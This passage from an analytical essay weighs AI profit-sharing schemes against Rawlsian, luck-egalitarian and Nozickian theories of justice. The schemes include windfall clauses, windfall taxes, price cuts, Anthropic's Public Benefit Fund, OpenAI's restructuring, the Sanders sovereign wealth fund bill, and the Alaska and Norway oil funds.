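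A windfall clause also raises the question of who controls the money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest written reasons for major decisions, approval by at least two people, and elections for some of the distributor's managers. They also suggest letting firms influence the spending to encourage them to sign. This could give the sample firm's owners a say over $313.5 billion a year in spending on other people's hospitals and schools. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that sharing between countries can start to resemble dependency. They note that in global health, poorer countries that provide genetic material for research often don't receive the benefits. Anthropic's plan to put 5% of its shares in a public benefit fund raises similar questions about who will choose the beneficiaries, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (2026).

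Rawls would add that the clause shares money but does not change who controls the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and set the question of control aside.

### Taxing the windfall instead

A tax would avoid several of these problems, because it also applies to firms that refuse to sign. Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income* (2023) ranks taxes as the most important long-term way to share AI profits, ahead of charity and company pledges. O'Keefe and colleagues concede in a shorter version of their proposal that taxation "might be overall preferable". They defend the clause by arguing that convincing a few firms is easier than convincing a political majority, and that a clause can send money abroad while governments mostly spend taxes at home. They would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, with an independent body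 deciding which taxes qualify.

Korinek and Lockwood classify windfall clauses as a way to prepare for transformative AI, along with public investment funds and broad ownership of AI companies. Once AI has displaced much human work, they expect governments to rely mostly on taxing consumption, and later perhaps on taxing capital that AI systems control. In the meantime, a windfall clause works like insurance. The firm owes little or nothing if AI disappoints, but if AI takes over most jobs, the payments arrive just as governments lose wage tax revenue.

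A clause also avoids the harm that a surprise tax does to later investment, because the owners promised the payment themselves and so expect it.

A tax that fell only on rent could take nearly all of it, while the illustrative clause takes 12% of the sample firm's rent. A low rate is safer when nobody can tell rent from a reward for risk, but the people who would have received the other 88% go without it.

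### Charging less in the first place

Schnidman and Korinek argue in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies* that a lab can do more good by lowering its prices than by making large profits and giving them away. High prices exclude people who would pay more than the service costs to run, and donating the profits later doesn't recover the benefit those people lose.

In an earlier example, a billion people would pay at most $600 a year for the sample firm's service, which costs $200 per subscriber to run and sells for $1,200. If the firm cut its price to $300, they would all subscribe, bringing the total to four billion subscribers. Each would pay $100 above running costs, which would provide the $0.4 trillion a year that investors needed. Existing subscribers would save $2.7 trillion a year and new ones would gain $300 billion, for a total of $3 trillion, while the owners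 would give up $2.6 trillion. The $400 billion difference is the value of the new subscriptions above their running costs.

Schnidman and Korinek also suggest charging less in poor countries. If the sample firm kept its price at $1,200 and charged the new billion subscribers $250, it would earn an extra $50 billion a year, as long as its other customers couldn't buy at the lower price. Each new subscriber would gain $350. Sharing this way costs the owners nothing, so even a selfish firm would have a reason to do it.

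Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, agree that an AI firm with a lot of market power does most for society by not exploiting it, with a possible exception in the very short run, when cheap AI might displace workers faster than the labor market can adjust. They conclude that a firm that cares equally about welfare and stability should at first charge close to its profit-maximizing price, and later move closer to the cost of running the service. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, show that cheap AI can reduce displaced workers' real wages by taking over their work, and that those wages can fall again if a dominant supplier later raises its prices.

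Nozick would leave the price to the owners. Luck egalitarians and Rawls would notice that a price cut helps people in proportion to how much they use the service, so a bank that replaces thousands of clerks with AI might save far more than any of the clerks. In the example, four billion people still wouldn't subscribe at $300, and many of them would be among the poorest in the world. They would get nothing from the lower price, but a windfall clause could send them money.

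## Real profit-sharing plans judged by the three theories

Most of the plans that AI companies and politicians have proposed since 2019 involve giving away company shares, whereas a windfall clause distributes profits. The plans differ in who decides how many shares to give.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on October 18, 2026, a month before its shares began trading. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. Each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline, the board may choose to add another 2%. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, and Anthropic gives AI's effect on workers as an example of what it might address. Anthropic says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

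Anthropic did not disclose the baseline in October. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, summarizing a TechCrunch report, says the baseline is the listing price of $83, so the first extra 2% could come at $124.50. It puts the original 5% at nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion. Press reports conflict on whether the fund has received the shares yet. If the matter goes to a general stockholder vote, the founders can decide it alone, because they have 50.1% of the votes on such matters, according to *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic's filing for the listing.

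The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says it preferred this form to a charity because the fund can switch between kinds of giving. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, agrees that this form allows some payments to individuals that a charity could not make, according to Boston 25 News. Anthropic gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit* reports that Anthropic likens the growing stake to awards that give executives more shares as a company's value rises, except that the public would benefit.

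Critics object mainly to what Anthropic has left open. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Boston University law professor Steven Dean says the fund need not give anything away, whereas a foundation must pay out 5% of its assets every year. He also says Anthropic could take the money back. Mittendorf calls the announcement more a statement of intention than an act. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, accuses Anthropic of courting public favor "while still holding control and resisting disclosure." Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomes the commitment but finds it too abstract to assess.

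Some of the complaints are weaker. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic had put 20% of its equity into the company that holds the fund (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*). The fund's share is 5%. The 20% figure also counts the founders' pledge to donate 80% of their own shares and a program that matches employees' donations (The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*). The investor Vijar Kohli objected that the fund would dilute other stockholders' votes. But Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, so the fund probably adds no votes while Anthropic owns it.

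Control of the fund therefore depends on control of Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. The existing trustees choose new ones (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The people the fund might help have no vote under any of these arrangements. Anthropic has promised more details on governance and a report on its public benefit work.

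Under Nozick's principle of transfer, Anthropic has not yet given the shares away, because its own subsidiary holds them. The company would therefore wrong nobody by taking them back. Stockholders who dislike the fund also have little to complain about. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' interests against a public purpose, and it announced the fund before it sold shares to the public.

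Rawls would not object to the fund, but it would not satisfy him, because Anthropic's board decides whether the poorest receive anything and how much. He might also worry about influence, because a company that pays for much of the research on how AI affects workers can shape public debate without lobbying.

Luck egalitarians would approve of helping displaced workers, but an $80 billion fund could help relatively few of them. If it paid out 5% a year, as a foundation must, it could replace lost annual incomes of $40,000 for 100,000 people.

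Elon Musk recommended that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public, which would come to about $235 for each of 340 million Americans. Musk has promised every child in the United States a share of SpaceX, worth about $150. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Marketplace that the SpaceX gift would cost him roughly $10 billion, but that he could save about $7 billion in taxes by giving through a charitable vehicle. Nozick would say that the tax saving was Musk's own money, while Rawls would say that taxpayers had paid for most of the gift.

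### The fund compared with a windfall clause

Anthropic's fund grows with the company's value, while payments under a windfall clause depend on profits relative to gross world product. Also unlike a windfall clause, the fund gives nobody outside the company a way to demand a payment.

The fund does better than the illustrative clause if Anthropic is only moderately successful. Buyers of Anthropic's shares are counting on average profits of about $150 billion a year. In a world economy of $150 trillion, that is 0.1%, the point where the clause starts to apply, so the clause would collect nothing. By contrast, five percent of those profits is $7.5 billion a year.

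If Anthropic grew as large as the sample firm, with its value rising from $1.5 trillion to $30 trillion and profits of $3 trillion a year, the result would depend on the board.

| Plan | Share of profit | Amount per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Fund, if the board never adds shares | 5% | 150 |
| Illustrative windfall clause | 10.45% | 313.5 |
| Fund, if the board adds 2% at every step | 19% | 570 |

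The last row assumes that each 50% rise is measured from the previous step, which gives seven steps. If each rise were half of the original baseline, there would be 38 steps and the fund would end up with 81% of the company, which Anthropic is very unlikely to have intended. The board has full discretion over the difference between $150 billion and $570 billion, and it would decide after the company had become enormously rich, whereas a windfall clause binds the owners beforehand.

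### OpenAI's cap and its replacement

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money from investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it expected lower limits for later investors.

A cap works much as the difference principle would, since investors keep enough to make the bet worthwhile and the excess goes to other people. But a hundredfold return is very generous, because investors need that much only if the chance of success is about one in 100. The sample firm is worth 30 times the $1 trillion its investors put in, so under the same cap they would collect all the profit for 33 years before the nonprofit received anything.

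OpenAI abandoned the cap on investors' returns when it restructured in October 2025. Investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether the foundation gained or lost from this depends on how high the cap would have been. The table shows three arrangements applied to the sample firm at a 10% discount rate.

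| Arrangement | When the nonprofit starts to collect | Value of its claim today ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 times the investment | After 33 years | 1.3 |
| Cap of 10 times the investment | After 3.3 years | 21.8 |
| 26% of the shares | At once | 7.8 |

The restructuring replaced a claim on the most extreme profits with a share of all profits. That is a good exchange if the cap was very high or the company is only fairly successful, but a bad one if later investors had low caps and OpenAI becomes as profitable as the sample firm.

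For Nozick, the restructuring was just if everyone who held a claim freely agreed to it. The nonprofit's directors agreed on its behalf, but most of them also sat on the company's board, so they may not have bargained hard. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, reviewed the plan and let it proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions. If the nonprofit received less than its claim was worth, and its directors had no authority to give the difference away, Nozick's principle of rectification would apply.

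The foundation has a stronger position than Anthropic's fund in one respect. It is a separate charity that owns its shares, so OpenAI cannot simply take them back. The foundation also controls the company. Rawls would still prefer a public rule, because a few directors choose who benefits and the law does not require other AI companies to do the same. Luck egalitarians would judge the foundation by where its grants go. Earlier in 2026 it committed $1 billion to grantmaking, less than 1% of its stake's value at the restructuring.

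### Proposals for public ownership

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would own a stake in growth from AI across many companies, not just OpenAI. Boston 25 News reports that the fund would invest in a handful of assets and pay the returns directly to people, whether or not they own any investments. OpenAI has not settled how the fund would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

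Nozick's verdict would depend on how the fund got its money. He would allow companies to contribute shares voluntarily, but not a government to buy shares with taxes. Rawls would find the proposal attractive as an early way of spreading ownership. He would ask whether citizens would have any control over the fund or only receive its payments.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants that Intel had already been promised. It agreed to be a passive owner without a board seat. Neither step gave citizens a direct share of AI profits. On Nozick's theory, taking shares in return for the grants would not undo the injustice of the taxes that funded them, although it might be fairer to taxpayers than giving the money away.

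### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further. The bill, whose text he released on June 18, 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies would pay in stock, according to Roll Call (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that a company with other businesses would hand over a stake only in its AI business.

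The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026) says that a seven-member commission would manage the fund and hold its voting shares. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would distribute 5% a year, which he projects would give each American about $1,000 at first (Particle.news' *Sanders Introduces Bill to Turn Half of Major AI Firms' Stock*). The bill also allows spending on health care, housing and education.

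Sanders argues that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity," as Thomson Reuters quotes him, and that the wealth it creates must therefore benefit humanity. But the bill's dividends would go only to Americans.

Sanders also claims that the government takes no risk and that companies would bear the losses if their value fell, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but a fund that owned half of each company would bear half of any fall in value, and its dividends would shrink too.

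American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, warns that giving the government a role in the boardroom would slow innovation and deprive consumers of new products. It also points out that companies would have to pay with new shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to give the public half. An Anthropic share bought at $83 would then be worth about $41.50.

The bill's greatest weakness under the difference principle is that it does not separate rent from the return investors need. The sample firm's investors would still have gone ahead, because half of $3 trillion a year is far more than the $0.4 trillion they required. They would have done so at any chance of success better than one in 15. But a firm expected to earn exactly $0.4 trillion would no longer find investors, even though it would have no rent to tax. The government also takes half of the winners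 but does not pay half of the losers' costs, which it would do under the cash-flow tax that Korinek and Lockwood describe.

The threshold also discourages start-ups from growing. If a start-up worth $10 billion with sales of $199 million crosses it, the owners keep half, so they gain from growing only if growth more than doubles the company's value. Many owners would rather sell to a larger firm that had already paid the tax.

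Rawls would also object to equal payments if larger payments to the poorest were possible. A 5% annual distribution from $7 trillion is $350 billion, which would give the 100 million poorest people in the country $3,500 each. Luck egalitarians would add that an executive who had grown rich from AI would get the same $1,000 as a translator who had lost $40,000 a year.

The bill has a better case on political equality, since it would break up concentrated ownership. The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity* reports that, under the plan Sanders first announced, the government would have equal representation on company boards and could block decisions it considered harmful to citizens. But a president could then appoint the people who held half the votes in companies whose chatbots answer questions about elections. Under Rawls's first principle, that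 is as objectionable as private domination. Giving the commissioners long fixed terms, or letting citizens vote the shares themselves, would reduce the danger.

The bill has not become law, and Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill because bills expire when a Congress ends, and the president could still veto it.

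### Alaska and Norway

Sanders cites Alaska's and Norway's funds as precedents. Both funds get their money from oil, which, unlike an AI model, nobody made. Neither government started its fund by taking half the shares of existing private companies.

Alaska sold oil leases at Prudhoe Bay for about $900 million in 1969 and spent the money within a few years. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of the royalties and other income from the state's minerals into a permanent fund. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not the principal, which it may only invest. Since 1982 the state has paid an annual dividend to residents, including children, who have lived there for a full calendar year and intend to stay. Everyone receives the same amount, $1,000 in 2025.

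Alaska originally planned to pay adults $50 for each year they had lived in the state since 1959. The US Supreme Court struck that plan down in 1982 because it treated newer residents as less deserving. Luck egalitarians would probably agree that the year someone's parents moved to Alaska is a poor reason to pay them more.

Alaska's royalties are closer to rent than to a tax, since the state owns the land. Nozick would therefore ask how the state got the land. The United States bought its claim to Alaska from Russia in 1867 without asking the people who lived there, and later granted the state about 100 million acres. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' claims with 44 million acres and almost $1 billion. If that was less than they were owed, part of every dividend should go to them.

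Norway puts the government's net income from oil, including its 78% tax on oil profits, into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, or around $360,000 for each Norwegian. The fund invests only abroad, and under a spending rule, governments should use about 3% of its value a year, which is the return they expect after inflation. That is nearly $11,000 per person, and it pays for public services through the ordinary budget, with no dividend to citizens.

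Norway's oil tax is also close to the cash-flow tax that Korinek and Lockwood thought governments would find hard to apply. Since 2022, companies have been able to deduct oil investments immediately under the special tax, and the state refunds the tax value of their losses. The state therefore pays much of the cost of dry wells and takes much of the profit from successful ones. Governments could copy this feature in an AI tax without claiming that AI is a natural resource.

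Rawls would probably rate Norway's plan highest. The rules are public, companies know them before they invest, and saving the principal respects his requirement that each generation leave enough for later ones to maintain just institutions. Luck egalitarians would be less satisfied, because most of the benefit goes to people who happened to be born in Norway. Nozick would reject the tax regardless of what Norway did with the money.

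The table assumes that no past injustice justifies the transfer. "Required" means the theory demands something of this kind, even if the details could be better.

| Plan | Rawls | Luck egalitarians | Nozick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | Permitted, but no substitute for just taxes | Permitted; its merit depends on who gets the money | Permitted, as the owners' choice |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Permitted, on the same ground | Permitted, on the same ground | Permitted, if the nonprofit validly gave up its old claim |
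| OpenAI's proposed wealth fund | Required, if it would help the poorest most | Permitted, but equal payments ignore bad luck | Permitted if companies volunteer, forbidden if taxes pay for it |
| Sanders bill | Not required in this form, because it also takes returns that investors need | Sharing required, but not in equal payments to Americans only | Forbidden, because it takes shares by force |
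| Alaska's fund | Permitted, but equal dividends may not help the poorest most | Permitted, but it leaves out people born elsewhere | Permitted only if the state's title to the land is just |
| Norway's tax and fund | Required, as a known tax mostly on rent | Required at home, but too narrow | Forbidden, because the tax is compulsory |
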